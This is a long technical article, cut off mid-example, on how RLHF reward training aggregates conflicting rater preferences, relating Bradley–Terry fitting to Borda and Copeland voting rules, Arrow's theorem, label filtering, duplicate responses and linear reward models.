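# Combining conflicting human feedback: aggregation rules for reward models and tests of simulated raters

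## Raters, responses and rules: the terms of the problem

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, to people's judgments of its output. People compare two answers to the same question and mark the better one. Developers fit a scoring function to those marks, then train the model further to make high-scoring answers more likely. People often disagree about which answer is better, but the scoring function gives each answer only one score, so training has to settle each disagreement by some rule, even if nobody chose it.

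Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, has dealt with this problem since the 18th century, mostly for elections. Drawing on a December 2023 workshop in Berkeley, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues argued in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) that developers should borrow from the theory when deciding whom to ask, in what form, and how to combine the answers. Ordinary training already combines the answers, in a way they called "rather intransparent or flawed".

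### From comparisons to a trained model

Human feedback starts with a prompt (a question or the whole conversation so far) and two or more responses, usually sampled from the model itself. A rater (a person who compares or scores responses) picks the better of two. Some developers instead ask raters to rank a longer list, then break the ranking into pairs.

Next comes the reward model, a function that takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns a single score $r(x,y)$. Developers usually fit it with the Bradley–Terry model, the assumption that the chance of a rater preferring $y$ to $y'$ depends only on the difference of their scores:

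$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))}}$$

If two responses have equal scores, a rater has a 50% chance of preferring either one. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scored response a 73% chance of being preferred, and a gap of 0.04 gives it a 51% chance. Fitting means finding the scores that make the recorded comparisons most probable.

The last step trains the policy, which is the language model treated as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. Training raises the policy's average score and penalises it for moving away from the starting policy. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the ideal result: the new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability times $e^{\beta r(x,y)}$, where $\beta$ sets how strongly training favours high scores. They warn that a large $\beta$ magnifies small gaps.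 A score gap of 0.04, which corresponds to a 51–49 split among raters, multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring response over the other by 1.04 when $\beta$ is 1 and by about 7.4 when $\beta$ is 50.

One variant, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the separate reward model and trains the policy directly on the comparisons. Another, constitutional AI, replaces many of the human comparisons with a model's judgments under a list of written principles. Somebody still has to choose those principles, so the conflict moves to that choice instead of being resolved.

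### One profile, two winners

A preference profile is the full list of raters' rankings of the responses to one prompt. For example, 51 of 100 raters might rank three responses A over B over C, while the other 49 rank them B over C over A. The pairwise shares can be calculated from the profile. For each pair of responses, the share is the fraction of raters who prefer the first to the second.

| Response | Share against A | Share against B | Share against C | Sum of shares | Majorities won |
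|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.51 | 0.51 | 1.02 | 2 |
| B | 0.49 | – | 1.00 | 1.49 | 1 |
| C | 0.49 | 0.00 | – | 0.49 | 0 |

A beats B by 51 to 49, and C by the same margin. That makes A the Condorcet winner, a response that beats every other response in a head-to-head majority vote. The Copeland rule ranks responses by the number of others they beat by majority, so it always puts a Condorcet winner first. Here it ranks A first, B second and C third.

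The Borda rule ranks responses by their average pairwise share against the others. Averaging only halves the sums in the table, so B wins with 0.745, A follows with 0.51, and C trails with 0.245. (The older way of counting gives two points for a first place and one for a second, and yields 149, 102 and 49: the same thing.)

A majority prefers A to each alternative, but 49 raters put A last, while nobody puts B lower than second. Borda and Condorcet themselves began the argument over which option should win in such cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* reports it as still open, with Mathias Risse and Steven Brams on Condorcet's side and Donald Saari and Michael Dummett on Borda's. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda rule as favouring broad acceptability over narrow majorities, and they record the standard complaint that it rewards blandness. More awkwardly,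 the Borda result here depends on C, which no rater ranks first. Beating C contributes 1.00 of B's 1.49, and if C is removed, A wins under both rules.

Developers in effect use both rules. Halpern and colleagues explain that Bradley–Terry training with unlimited data and freely adjustable scores ranks responses by Borda, and that the same training ranks them by Copeland if developers first replace the raters' split on each pair with the majority's choice. The next section gives the derivation.

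### Majority cycles and Arrow's theorem

Majorities do not always produce a ranking. Suppose three equal groups of raters hold the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB. Two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. This loop is called a majority cycle, or Condorcet cycle, and it can arise even though each rater is consistent. No response in it is a Condorcet winner. Copeland returns a three-way tie because each response wins one contest, and Borda does too because each response's pairwise shares sum to 1.

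When a cycle is less symmetrical, different rules can elect different winners. Conitzer and colleagues give a profile of 23 voters in which four rank ABC, four ACB, nine BCA, four CAB and two CBA. Majorities prefer A to B (12 to 11), B to C (13 to 10) and C to A (15 to 8). Borda elects C by a single point. Instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places, elects A. Ranked pairs discards the narrowest majority in the cycle, A over B, and elects B.

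In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining raters' rankings of three or more responses can meet all of five conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) sets them out. First, the rule must accept any profile. Second, it must always return a ranking, which may include ties but not cycles. Third, if every rater prefers one response to another, the collective ranking must agree. Fourth, no single rater may be a dictator whose strict preferences always prevail. Fifth, the collective order of any two responses may depend only on how raters order those two, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives.

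Borda and Copeland both violate independence. In the running example, if the 49 raters move C to the bottom, they now rank B, A, C. No rater has changed the order of A and B, but the Borda sums become 1.51 for A and 1.49 for B, so A takes the lead. Under Copeland, A and B tie in the three-way cycle. If C moves to the bottom of all three rankings, A finishes ahead of B, although again no rater has changed the order of A and B.

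Conitzer and colleagues conclude that anyone who wants to avoid dictators, oligarchies and vetoes has to relax independence. A Stanford textbook chapter, *Aggregation*, describes a weaker version of independence that Borda satisfies, in which the number of responses a rater places between A and B may also count. Counting them seems defensible, since a rater who puts C between B and A may well care more about the difference than one who puts them side by side. But the gap may also mean only that C happened to be in the sample.

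A related complaint concerns adding or removing a response entirely, as when C is removed from the table above. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) argues that standard RLHF violates independence in this sense. Arrow motivated his condition with the example of a candidate who dies after the polls close, but scholars have long disputed whether the example illustrates his condition or a different one.

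The theorem concerns rules that must handle every possible profile, and raters' actual preferences may be more orderly than that. It also covers only rankings, so it does not apply to a rule that uses the strength of people's preferences and compares strengths between people. Responses can still be scored in a particular case. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) separates Arrow's result from the narrower question of whether a reward model can reproduce the majority's preference on every pair. It can unless the majority preferences contain a cycle. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 reproduce them in the running example, but no scores can do so for the three equal groups. Any longer cycle also contains a cycle of three, so checking triples is enough to detect one.

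Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, caution against reading Arrow's theorem to mean that taking direct input from the public is hopeless. They argue that which conditions are worth insisting on depends on the decision at hand.

### How the setting differs from an election

In textbook voting theory, an election has a fixed list of candidates and every voter can rank all of them. Dai and Fleisig find that learning from human feedback differs from this at every stage. A language model can always generate another response, so A, B and C are only a sample of its possible responses. Each rater sees only a handful of pairs, and the raters may not resemble the people who will use the model. An election only has to produce a winner, but a reward model has to score responses that nobody has compared. Halpern and colleagues say its scores must generalize to new responses,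 new prompts and new people. Users interact with the policy rather than the reward model, so even a reward model with every desirable property is only an intermediate product.

Developers therefore never see the profile. At best they can estimate the pairwise shares, and very different profiles can have the same shares. If half the raters rank A, B, C and half rank C, B, A, every pair splits evenly. The same happens if all six rankings are equally common, or if every rater is indifferent and picks at random. Borda and Copeland need only the shares, so both can run on such data, but they give the same result for a polarised population as for an indifferent one with the same shares.

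Familiar voting criteria also need rewriting. Dai and Fleisig drop some of them, such as the requirement that a rule never produce ties, which matters little when the output is a set of scores. They restate others to cover unseen responses and raters. Their restated Condorcet condition compares the average utility of two responses over the population, so it is no longer a majority condition. If the 51 raters in the example put A ahead of B by one unit and the 49 put B ahead of A by two, B has the higher average utility even though the majority prefers A.

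The two 2024 papers also disagree about strategic answers. Dai and Fleisig consider them less of a concern when there are very many responses and the output is a score. Conitzer and colleagues describe a rater who thinks a response deserves 3 out of 10, expects two others to give it 6, and so reports 0, which lowers the average from 5 to 4. Their example also involves a score, and the strategy works on one response at a time, so having many responses does not protect against it. Having many raters might, since each would then move the average very little. Taking the median would also protect against it, since the median stays at 6 whatever this rater reports.

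### Three readings of a disagreement

Nothing so far explains why the 51 and the 49 differ, and the choice of rule turns on it.

Raters may differ because some of them are wrong. In that case, one response is better, and the raters who missed this were tired, hurried or not knowledgeable enough to judge. Combining their answers is then an estimation problem, and a good rule tends to find the better response. More raters help. Giving experts extra weight may also help, even though it breaks anonymity, the usual democratic requirement that it should not matter who cast which ballot. On this reading, A's victory over B is weak evidence that A is better, since a fair coin tossed 100 times comes up heads 51 times or more in 46% of trials.

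However, simple error does not easily explain the running example. If the data came from one scale of quality plus random slips, the Bradley–Terry formula would score A 0.04 above both B and C. B and C would then have equal scores and should split the raters evenly, but all 100 prefer B. This pattern suggests that there are two kinds of rater.

Perhaps, then, the raters want different things. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this preference ambiguity and distinguishes it from noise in the labels. For example, one user likes a detailed answer and another finds it too verbose. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives a more serious example. Asked when Malaysia became independent, a person may think of 1957, when the Federation of Malaya did, or of 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia. More data will not show that either group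 is wrong. Choosing between A and B becomes a question of fairness between groups, and the old argument between Condorcet and Borda applies in full. The disagreement may also be a reason to choose neither response and instead give an answer that mentions both dates.

Chua and colleagues tried to measure how common such cases are. They had 20 Malaysian participants mark each of three responses as acceptable or not, with three participants per prompt. On 79% of 107 prompts, at least two responses were each accepted by a majority. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because participants accepted about 65% of the responses overall, and accepting responses independently at random at that rate would give an expected figure of about 80%. The participants' written reasons, some of which set out a coherent local or practical point of view, support the claim better.

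The third possibility is that many raters had no settled preference to report. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on sixty years of survey research to make this case. In 1964 Philip Converse found that people who answered the same question months apart gave close to random answers on several political issues. Other people form a view only when asked, and it shifts with the wording, so a "90% survival rate" and a "10% mortality rate" lead to different choices. Ghafouri and colleagues concede that clear differences in quality probably elicit stable preferences, and that a rater who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference worth training on. But no voting rule can correct for answers that reflect no preference, so they would exclude those answers or give them less weight before counting votes.

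Asking a rater the same question twice helps show whether a disagreement reflects values, because a rater with a real difference of values should give the same answer both times. But raters can also answer consistently and disagree because they interpret the question differently. If one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean supportive, they will seem to disagree about values when they are answering different questions. Ghafouri and colleagues would rewrite the instructions in that case.

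Cleaning the data is not neutral either. Conitzer and colleagues ask whether the "true" preferences behind the noise correspond to anything real, and whether someone could use such corrections to get rid of inconvenient feedback. In the running example, dropping just three of the 51 raters who prefer A as inconsistent would let B beat A by 49 to 48 and become the Condorcet winner.

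## How standard reward training combines conflicting labels

In the idealised case, Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by Borda score when developers use every label, and by Copeland score when they first reduce each pair to its majority choice. Both results follow from the conditions that hold at the minimum of the training loss.

### The loss and its lowest point

Take one prompt with $n$ responses. Let $r_i$ be the score of response $i$, and let $p_{ij}$ be the share of raters who prefer $i$ to $j$, so that $p_{ij}+p_{ji}=1$. Suppose that developers know every share exactly, give every pair equal weight, and let each response have its own score, free to take any value. The Bradley–Terry loss is then

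$$L(r) = -\sum_{i<j}\Big[p_{ij}\log\sigma(r_i-r_j)+p_{ji}\log\sigma(r_j-r_i)\Big],\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry formula. Each term is the negative logarithm of the probability that the scores assign to an answer, weighted by the share of raters who gave that answer. The loss is high when many raters gave answers with low probability under the scores.

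At the lowest point, the derivative with respect to every score is zero. The derivative of $\log\sigma(t)$ is $1-\sigma(t)$, and the derivative of $\log\sigma(-t)$ is $-\sigma(t)$, so

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r_i} = -\sum_{j\neq i}\Big[p_{ij}\big(1-\sigma(r_i-r_j)\big)-p_{ji}\,\sigma(r_i-r_j)\Big]$$

Multiplying out, $\sigma(r_i-r_j)$ appears once with weight $p_{ij}$ and once with weight $p_{ji}$. The two weights sum to 1, which leaves

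$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r_i} = \sum_{j\neq i}\Big[\sigma(r_i-r_j)-p_{ij}\Big]$$

Setting this to zero gives one condition for each response:

$$\sum_{j\neq i}\sigma(r_i-r_j)=\sum_{j\neq i}p_{ij}$$

The right-hand side is the sum of the response's observed pairwise shares, which is its Borda score multiplied by $n-1$. The left-hand side is the sum predicted by the fitted scores. The best fit therefore matches every response's observed total, though its predictions for individual pairs may be wrong.

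Define $f(t)=\sum_{k}\sigma(t-r_k)$, where $k$ runs over all the responses. At $t=r_i$ the sum includes response $i$ compared with itself, which contributes $\sigma(0)=\tfrac12$, so $f(r_i)=\tfrac12+\sum_{j\neq i}p_{ij}$. Since $f$ is the same for every response and always increases with $t$, one response has a higher score than another exactly when its pairwise shares have a higher sum.

### A result with a long history

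The logician Ernst Zermelo introduced the model in 1929 to rate tournament players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, according to *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022). Halpern and colleagues find the condition on the totals in Zermelo's paper and in later work by Bradley and Terry, Lester Ford (1957), Henry Daniels (1969) and Thomas Jech (1983). All of these authors assumed that the model had generated the comparisons. Under that assumption the link to Borda is harmless, because there is one true scale and Borda and Copeland both recover its order. Anderson, Dandurova, Falk and Yeganova stated the result in close to its present form in 2009.

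Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, applied this result to RLHF, crediting Rajkumar and Agarwal (2014) with similar results. Their version holds even if the Bradley–Terry model is false. It covers what they call hidden context, which is anything that affects a rater's answer but is not an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity or instructions. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, for example, some raters chose the more helpful response and others the more harmless one, and merging the two sets hides which question each rater was answering. The derivation above uses only the shares, so it gives the same order whether the raters made mistakes, wanted different things or followed different instructions.

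Standard reward training matches Borda only if the model can score each response independently. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that a reward function restricted to a linear form cannot reproduce Borda. The match also depends on weighting all pairs equally. In the running example, A would overtake B if developers compared A with B more than 24.5 times as often as they compared each of the other two pairs.

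### Fitting the running example

Only gaps between scores affect the loss, so A's score can be set at 0. The best fit then gives B a score of 0.71 and C a score of −0.80. The fitted probabilities are some way from what the raters said:

| Comparison | Share of raters | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| B over C | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| C over A | 0.49 | 0.31 |

The fitted probabilities still add up to the same totals as the shares in the table of pairwise shares: 0.33 + 0.69 = 1.02 for A, 0.67 + 0.82 = 1.49 for B, and 0.31 + 0.18 = 0.49 for C.

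Each fitted probability in the table is 0.18 too low. The errors are equal because a fit that understates A's share against B must overstate A's share against C by the same amount to keep A's total right, and the same constraint applies to B and C. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) give the general reason why the errors cannot all be zero in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*. Under any single set of scores, the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A must sum to zero. For the three equal groups with rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, they sum to $3\log 2$. In the running example, the log-odds of B over C are infinite because the raters are unanimous, so a profile can be impossible to fit exactly even when it contains no majority cycle.

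B scores highest because the raters' agreement that B beats C has more effect on the total loss than the narrow majority for A over B. Equal scores for all three responses would give a loss of 0.69 on each pair, or 2.08 in total. The best fit has a higher loss of 0.76 on each of the two pairs that include A, but a loss of only 0.20 on B against C, for a total of 1.72. If A has to score at least as high as B, the total cannot fall below 1.81.

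Training the policy then uses the gap of 0.71 to raise the odds of producing B rather than A. These odds double with $\beta=1$ and rise about 35-fold with $\beta=5$, even though 51 of the 100 raters prefer A.

Larger majorities can lose as well. In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, three of five people rank blue over red over green, and the other two rank red over green over blue. Red beats blue by 7 Borda points to 6. With $n$ responses, a response that a fraction $m$ of raters rank first can lose whenever $m<(n-1)/n$. The worst case is when those raters all rank the same rival second, while everyone else ranks that rival first and the response last. The limit is two thirds for three responses and eight ninths for nine.

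Borda does not reliably reflect how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues construct a case in which A is worth 10 to 60% of people and 0 to the rest, B is worth 3 to 90% and 1 to the rest, and C is worth 2 to everybody. A has the highest average utility, at 6 against B's 2.8, and majorities prefer it to both alternatives. B still wins under Borda, which adds up the shares of people who prefer an option to each alternative, giving 1.3 for B and 1.2 for A. Most of B's total comes from the 90% of people who slightly prefer it to C.

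Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that raters can gain by misreporting their preferences. In the running example, if 48 of the 51 who prefer A claimed to like C better than B, B's sum would fall from 1.49 to 1.01, and A would win with 1.02.

### What developers do to the labels first

Those results assume that every label is used in the loss. A developer with several labels for the same pair can keep them all, so that a 3–2 split becomes three comparisons one way and two the other. They can also keep only the majority's choice, or discard the pair as too contentious to be useful.

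Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) combined the last two in building HelpSteer3-Preference, a public NVIDIA dataset of 40,476 samples, each with two responses to compare. Three to five raters judged each sample on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The scale had no zero, but raters could declare both responses invalid, and the sample was removed if any rater did. From the remaining scores, Wang and colleagues kept the three that agreed most closely. They dropped the sample if those three differed by more than 2, and otherwise rounded their average to a whole number. They treated a result of 0 as a tie and left ties out of reward-model training.

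How this procedure treats a real split depends heavily on the number of raters. Suppose everyone in the running example feels equally strongly, so A's supporters all give A–B a score of −2 and B's supporters all give it 2. Among five raters, at least three will always give the same score. The procedure keeps three matching scores and removes the dissenters, so a 3–2 split goes into training as a clear preference with no sign of disagreement. With three raters, a single dissenter gets the sample dropped, and all three agree just 25% of the time. If feelings are milder, with two scores of −1 and one of 1, the sample is kept, but the average rounds to 0 and training ignores it.

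Wang and colleagues drop samples with wide disagreement because, they argue, it suggests that the task is too subjective or that raters overlooked something important. But the scores alone cannot distinguish such mistakes from real differences in what people want. Filtering also makes the raters look more unanimous than they were. The dataset's weighted Cohen's kappa is 0.89, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This was measured after filtering, which Wang and colleagues name as one reason it is so high.

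Dropping contested pairs can even determine which option ranks first. In the running example, a filter that removed every near-even split would remove A against B and A against C, leaving only B against C. With no comparisons for A, any fit that keeps scores close to zero would put A between B and C. B would rank first because the filter had removed all the evidence for A.

### Majority labels and the Copeland rule

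Now suppose that developers keep every pair but replace the raters' split with the majority's choice. Let $m_{ij}$ be 1 if a majority prefers $i$ to $j$ and 0 otherwise, and replace $p_{ij}$ with $m_{ij}$ in the loss. Apart from assuming that the loss has a lowest point, the derivation used only $p_{ij}+p_{ji}=1$, and $m_{ij}+m_{ji}=1$ also holds if there are no exact ties. The sum of shares becomes the number of other responses that a response beats by majority, and the scores follow the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by that number. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, prove this and call the method Copeland RLHF.

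Xiao and colleagues show that, when every rater gives a complete ranking, the changed method puts a Condorcet winner first, reproduces the majority ranking whenever the pairwise majorities form one, and puts first any response that more than half of the raters rank first. It also ranks B above C if every rater prefers B to C, because B then beats C and every response that C beats, which gives it more wins.

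However, the proof has a gap. It starts from the condition that each response's fitted probabilities sum to its number of wins. In the running example, A wins two majorities, so its two fitted probabilities would have to sum to 2, which is impossible because each is below 1 for any finite scores. The loss keeps falling as A's score rises and never reaches a minimum. The same problem arises for every Condorcet winner, which is the case that matters most for the theorem.

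*Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley--Terry model* (2026) gives the general condition for a finite best fit. A chain of wins must lead from each response to every other, and one recorded win is enough for each link. The pooled data in the running example meet this condition. No rater prefers C to B, but some prefer C to A and some prefer A to B, so a chain leads from C to B through A. With majority labels, nothing beats A, so no chain leads to A and the condition fails.

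Siththaranjan and colleagues had already dealt with this problem by adding a small squared penalty, $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i r_i^2$, to the loss. The penalty makes extreme scores costly and guarantees a single lowest point. With $w_i$ for the number of majorities that response $i$ wins, the condition at that point is

$$\lambda r_i+\sum_{j\neq i}\sigma(r_i-r_j)=w_i$$

The earlier argument still works because $g(t)=\lambda t+\sum_k\sigma(t-r_k)$ always increases with $t$. Since $g(r_i)=w_i+\tfrac12$, more wins mean a higher score. Xiao and colleagues' conclusion therefore holds for the penalised fit, however small the penalty. By the same argument, the penalty leaves the Borda order unchanged when labels are pooled.

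What the penalty does change is the size of the gaps. These are the scores for the running example with majority labels:

| Penalty $\lambda$ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.76 | 0 | −1.76 |
| 0.01 | 3.39 | 0 | −3.39 |
| 0.001 | 5.25 | 0 | −5.25 |

With $\beta=1$, training the policy multiplies the odds of A over B by about 6 at the largest of these penalties and by about 190 at the smallest. The scores would be the same if A had beaten B by 100 to 0. The penalty, a technical setting, therefore determines how strongly the policy favours A, and the size of the majority has no effect. Borda scores at least depend on the size of each majority, although they mix it with information about other responses.

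The majority among the recruited raters may also differ from the majority in the population. If 51% of a large population prefers A to B, most of a panel of five random raters will prefer A only 52% of the time. To match the population's majority 95% of the time, the panel would need about 6,800 raters for that one pair. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs many more raters and much more data, and leave experiments with it to future work.

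### One label per pair

Several theoretical papers had shown that standard reward training can overrule majorities, yet models trained this way perform well. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to developers usually collecting only one label for each pair, since a second would double the cost. The recorded share of raters preferring one response to the other is then always 0 or 1, so a response's sum of shares (its Borda score) equals its number of wins (its Copeland score). Standard training on such data ranks first any response that wins all its recorded comparisons, and it reproduces the recorded ranking if there is one.

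The argument holds for the recorded data if the fit includes a penalty. It also exposes a weakness in the earlier criticism, because the usual examples of Borda contradicting a majority include pairs with split votes, which cannot occur in a dataset with one label per pair. It is less certain that datasets in practice have only one label per pair. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent deployments take a majority vote over several labels, which would also give Copeland, but for a different reason, and HelpSteer3 has at least three labels for every sample.

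The larger difficulty is what "majority" means here. With one label per pair, the majority is a single person. Suppose that developers ask a fresh, randomly chosen rater about each pair in the running example. B always beats C. A beats B with probability 0.51 and, independently, beats C with probability 0.51. The possible records are:

| Recorded result | Probability | Order after training |
|---|---|---|
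| A beats B and C | 0.26 | A, B, C |
| B beats A and C | 0.49 | B first |
| A beats B, B beats C, C beats A | 0.25 | three-way tie |

Consistent with the theorem, training ranks the recorded winner first whenever there is one. Most raters prefer A to each alternative, but A is the recorded winner only about a quarter of the time, while B wins almost half the time. In the remaining quarter, B and C get equal scores even though all 100 raters prefer B to C. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that unanimity can fail in this way because the single labels may form a cycle.

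The outcome is different if one person judges all the pairs for a prompt. Xiao and colleagues quote OpenAI's description of InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, whose developers asked each rater to rank four to nine responses. If each prompt goes to one rater, a strict ranking can't contain cycles, and A wins 51% of the time and B 49%, which amounts to letting a randomly chosen rater decide each prompt.

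Single labels are more reliable when people largely agree. If 90% of the population prefers A to each of two alternatives, and a different randomly chosen rater labels each pair, A wins both of its comparisons 81% of the time. But Borda on the pooled labels would also choose A, so single labels offer no advantage in this case.

More generally, with three responses and a fresh rater for each pair, whenever Borda picks a response other than the population's Condorcet winner, single labels show the Condorcet winner winning both its comparisons less than half the time. Let A be the Condorcet winner, preferred to B by a share $q_1$ and to C by a share $q_2$. For B to win under Borda, its sum, which is at most $2-q_1$, must exceed A's sum of $q_1+q_2$, so $q_2<2-2q_1$. A's chance of winning both recorded comparisons, $q_1q_2$, is then less than $2q_1(1-q_1)$, which is at most one half. The same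 reasoning applies if C is the Borda winner. A real reward model shares parameters across prompts, so it partly pools single labels from similar prompts, which moves the result back towards Borda.

Xiao and colleagues call the respect for majorities that comes from using a single label per pair "largely incidental", a by-product of limited labelling budgets rather than a safeguard. They warn developers who collect several labels per pair that standard training may no longer respect majorities.

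## How the choice of responses and a shared scoring function change the result

The Borda result for pooled labels assumes a fixed list of responses and a separate score for each one. In practice, a language model supplies the responses and a single function scores them all. Either difference can change which response ranks first.

### Adding copies of C

A response's Borda score is an average over the responses in the sample. Halpern and colleagues write it as the chance that a random rater prefers the response to another drawn at random from the sampling distribution. Language models tend to put most of their probability for a prompt on a few basic answers, each of which comes out in many versions that differ only in wording, order or length. The number of versions in a sample depends little on what raters want.

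Suppose the running example contains several paraphrases of C. Raters keep them together in their rankings and split evenly when asked to compare one paraphrase with another. Nobody changes their mind about A, B or C, but the fit changes a good deal:

| Versions of C | Borda score of A | Borda score of B | Borda score of each C | Fitted score of B minus A | Odds of B over A multiplied by ($\beta=1$) |
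|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.745 | 0.245 | 0.71 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 1.20 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 0.915 | 0.415 | 2.08 | 8.0 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.954 | 0.454 | 2.82 | 17 |

A wins 51% of its comparisons whatever the sample contains. B wins every comparison with a version of C, so its average win rate rises with each version added. With ten versions of C, training the policy favours B over A about eight times as strongly as with one, although no rater ranks C first.

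The order can change too. If a fraction $c$ of the sampled responses are versions of C, and a response ties with its own copies, B's lead over A in Borda score is

$$0.49c-0.01(1-c)=0.5c-0.01$$

B therefore ranks first whenever C makes up more than 2% of the sample. A would rank first in a sample with one B, one C and 49 versions of A. A would rank first even in a sample with one A, one C and 49 versions of B, because the extra versions of B also reduce C's share.

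Majority labels do not reliably solve this. Under Copeland, A stays first in the running example no matter how many versions of C there are. But in the cycle formed by three equal groups, adding one copy of B gives A a second win, which breaks the three-way tie in A's favour.

### Weighting responses by the space around them

A voting rule is independent of clones if adding a duplicate candidate leaves the outcome unchanged. Tideman introduced this condition in 1987, and Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) adapt it to reward models in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*. They represent each response by an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that similar texts get similar lists, and measure the distance between embeddings.

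A training method is robust to approximate clones if, for every tolerance $\delta>0$, there is a distance $\varepsilon>0$ such that whenever someone adds a response $y'$ within $\varepsilon$ of an existing response $y$, the new scores of $y$ and $y'$ differ by at most $\delta$, and no existing response's score moves by more than $\delta$. The definition assumes that developers know the pairwise shares exactly, so it ignores sampling error. It is stricter than the usual voting condition because every score has to stay stable, not just the winner.

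Procaccia and colleagues prove that the standard fit with a squared penalty fails this test. In the table above, adding a second version of C widens the gap between the scores of B and A by 0.49, however similar the two versions of C are, so at least one of those two scores must change by more than 0.24.

Their remedy gives each response $i$ a weight $w_i$. Take the space $S$ of all possible responses, and let $w_i$ be the fraction of it that lies closer to $i$ than to any other sampled response. The weighted loss is

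$$L_w(r)=-\sum_{i\neq j}w_iw_j\,p_{ij}\log\sigma(r_i-r_j)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i w_i r_i^2$$

For example, let $S$ be a square with sides of length 1, with responses at three of its corners, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Their weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. If we add a near-copy of (1, 1) at (0.9, 1), the weight of the original falls to 0.025 and the copy has a weight of 0.395. Together they have 0.42, a little more than the original had alone, while the other two weights fall slightly to 0.34 and 0.24. As the copy moves closer to the original, their combined weight approaches 0.375 and the other two weights return to their original values. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted fit is robust to approximate clones, provided that the difference between any rater's valuations of two responses is at most some fixed multiple of the distance between them.

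The weighted fit ranks responses by a weighted average of their pairwise shares. If A, B and C start with equal weights, and C and its copies split C's weight, the gap between B and A stays at 0.71. The 2% threshold still applies, but now to how much of the space the region around C and its copies covers. B ranks first if the region covers more than 2%, and A ranks first if it covers less.

The result no longer depends on how many paraphrases the model produced, but on the embedding, the distance, and where developers draw the boundary of $S$. None of these choices is obvious. The weights give every part of the space equal importance, including parts that may correspond to no sensible text. The distance must also match what raters care about. Two answers about Malaysian independence that differ only in the year, 1957 or 1963, might lie very close together in an embedding, and the weighting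 would then treat them as near-copies even though the year is exactly what is in dispute. Halpern and colleagues point out that developers no longer have to detect duplicates, but they have to specify when two responses count as close.

Procaccia and colleagues also tried the method on a single prompt, "Describe Paris". The language model gpt-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of rater who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Standard training gave romance the highest average score on the original data, but gave art the highest once extra near-copies were added. The weighted version gave roughly the same averages on both datasets. Procaccia and colleagues built the data to contain near-copies, and they say the example is not evidence of how common the problem is.

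### When one function scores everything

A real reward model computes every score from the same parameters, so changing one score changes others.

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* studies the simplest version, which it calls linear social choice. Each response $c$ has a known list of $d$ features, $x_c$, and its reward is a weighted sum of them:

$$r_\theta(c)=\langle\theta,x_c\rangle=\theta_1x_{c,1}+\dots+\theta_dx_{c,d}$$

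Training chooses only the weights $\theta$. Developers can build such a model by removing the last layer of a pretrained language model, using the output of the remaining layers as the features, and fitting a linear layer on top, though they often train the features too. The model assumes that each rater ranks responses by a weighted sum of the same features, so raters differ only in their weights.

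Scoring all responses with one linear reward rules out many rankings. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) gives the example of three responses with a single feature equal to 0, 1 and 2. A linear reward can rank them only in increasing or decreasing order of the feature, which excludes the other four orders.

When each response has its own score, Bradley–Terry training respects unanimity, meaning that if every rater prefers response A to response B, A scores higher. A does at least as well as B against every other response and wins their direct comparison, so its Borda score must be higher. With a linear reward, unanimity is no longer guaranteed. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* proves that this failure occurs with essentially every convex loss that developers would use, including the Bradley–Terry loss.

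### How training can reverse a unanimous preference

The proof uses an example of three responses with two features each: D at (2, 1), E at (1, 1) and F at (0, 0). In the example, 60% of raters rank them D, E, F and 40% rank them F, E, D.

Every pair is now split 60–40. The best Bradley–Terry fit spaces the three scores evenly, at about 0.54 for D, 0.27 for E and 0 for F. Only the weights $\theta=(0.27,\,0)$ give these scores. The second feature gets no weight because it has the same value for D and E, and the first feature already accounts for the gap between E and F.

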